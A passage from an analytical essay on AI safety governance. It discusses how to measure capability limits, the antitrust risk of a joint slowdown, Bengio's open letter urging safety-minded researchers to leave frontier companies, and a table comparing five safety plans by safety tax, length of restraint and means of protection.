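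A company might be able to game the measure without lying. It could train on less code of the kind used in the test, so that its model did worse there than elsewhere. The companies also use different private code, so their figures can't be compared directly.

The push towards reinforcement learning would be especially bad for non-agentic AI. A Scientist AI is supposed to predict extremely well and receive no reward for the effects of its answers. A ceiling on predictive ability could stop its developers while leaving others free to train weaker predictors to pursue goals. A limit designed to make the mainstream plan safer could therefore block one of its main alternatives, unless the rules also covered the later stages of training or exempted systems that skip them.

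Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Kaplan's post does propose outside checks, including evaluators placed inside the companies. Without such checks, a developer that reached the limit first would have to trust rivals' measurements of their own models.

Agreeing on a limit also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.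 In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives companies a reason to make separate promises instead of a joint one. Separate promises carry less legal risk, but they are less reliable in a race because a company can withdraw its own at any time. A law requiring all developers to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

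These appeals are good evidence for the parity argument, because companies that could make AI safe on their own would have little need to ask rivals and governments for help. They are weaker evidence that the companies will accept strict limits, since a developer can support coordination in general and still oppose any rule that burdens it more than it burdens its competitors.

### Bengio's appeal to staff

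Bengio gives the people who work at these companies a different answer in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published in the online magazine Transformer in October 2026. He writes that he, Altman and Amodei had just given very similar speeches to the UN Security Council about the need to slow down, but that company leaders do not act as if they have a choice.

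The letter rejects both common arguments for racing: that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and that each company must do so first because it alone would use the result morally. Bengio also doubts that enough government regulation will come in time. He asks researchers to consider leaving, and says that LawZero and similar groups lack "time, and people like you".

The appeal is based on the idea that AI companies cannot race without skilled people. If enough of them left, the companies would slow down even without a treaty, and LawZero would gain the staff it needs. This could work faster than legislation because researchers can resign without anyone's permission.

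But each researcher faces the same problem as a company that considers stopping alone. If one person leaves, the company can hire a replacement who may care less about safety, and the race continues. The people most likely to leave are also those most worried about safety. Suppose a company has 900 researchers who make its models more capable and 100 who work on safety. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second leave, the company loses 18 capabilities researchers and 20 safety researchers, which is proportionally a much larger cut to its safety work.

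Bengio answers that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. If he is right, losing the 20 safety researchers matters less than it appears from the numbers. Losing them would also weaken Amodei's Race to the Top, which works only while companies compete for recruits who care about safety. Bengio wants such people to stay out of frontier companies altogether, while Amodei wants them to join the most responsible one.

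Amodei and Bengio also set different standards for acceptable risk. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero, but that the right choices can make them very small. Bengio writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, Bengio's standard would rule out his own project, since LawZero's safety case gives an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor but does not show that the chance is zero. A more defensible reading is that a company should not impose such a risk on everyone else when a safer approach may exist. That argument still requires someone to finish the safer approach before anyone finishes the dangerous one, so even if an appeal to staff succeeded, countries would still need to coordinate.

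### The five plans compared

The entries for Safeguarded AI describe the 2024 plan, before ARIA turned to protecting infrastructure.

| Plan | Safety tax | Length of restraint needed | Means of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Small for forecasts and advice; large for long software tasks and fast defence | Until a full-size system exists and researchers know how to build safe agents; no date | Guardrails for owners who install them; later, perhaps, a safe defending agent |
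| Safeguarded AI | Small for well-specified software; large for general assistants | Less than 15 years, if the plan succeeds | Gatekeepers at first; later, defences against rogue AI |
| Provably safe systems | Small for well-specified software; very large where nobody can write the specification | Permanent | Chips and machines that refuse to act without a proof |
| Cognitive emulation | Slower development and a deliberate cap on ability | Until its systems have helped make more powerful AI safe; no date | None against other people's agents |
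| Mainstream plan | Weeks or months at present standards; perhaps many years to make the risk very small | A few years if alignment is fairly easy; otherwise perhaps as long as Safeguarded AI | Agents that find flaws, write proofs and respond to attacks, if they are aligned |
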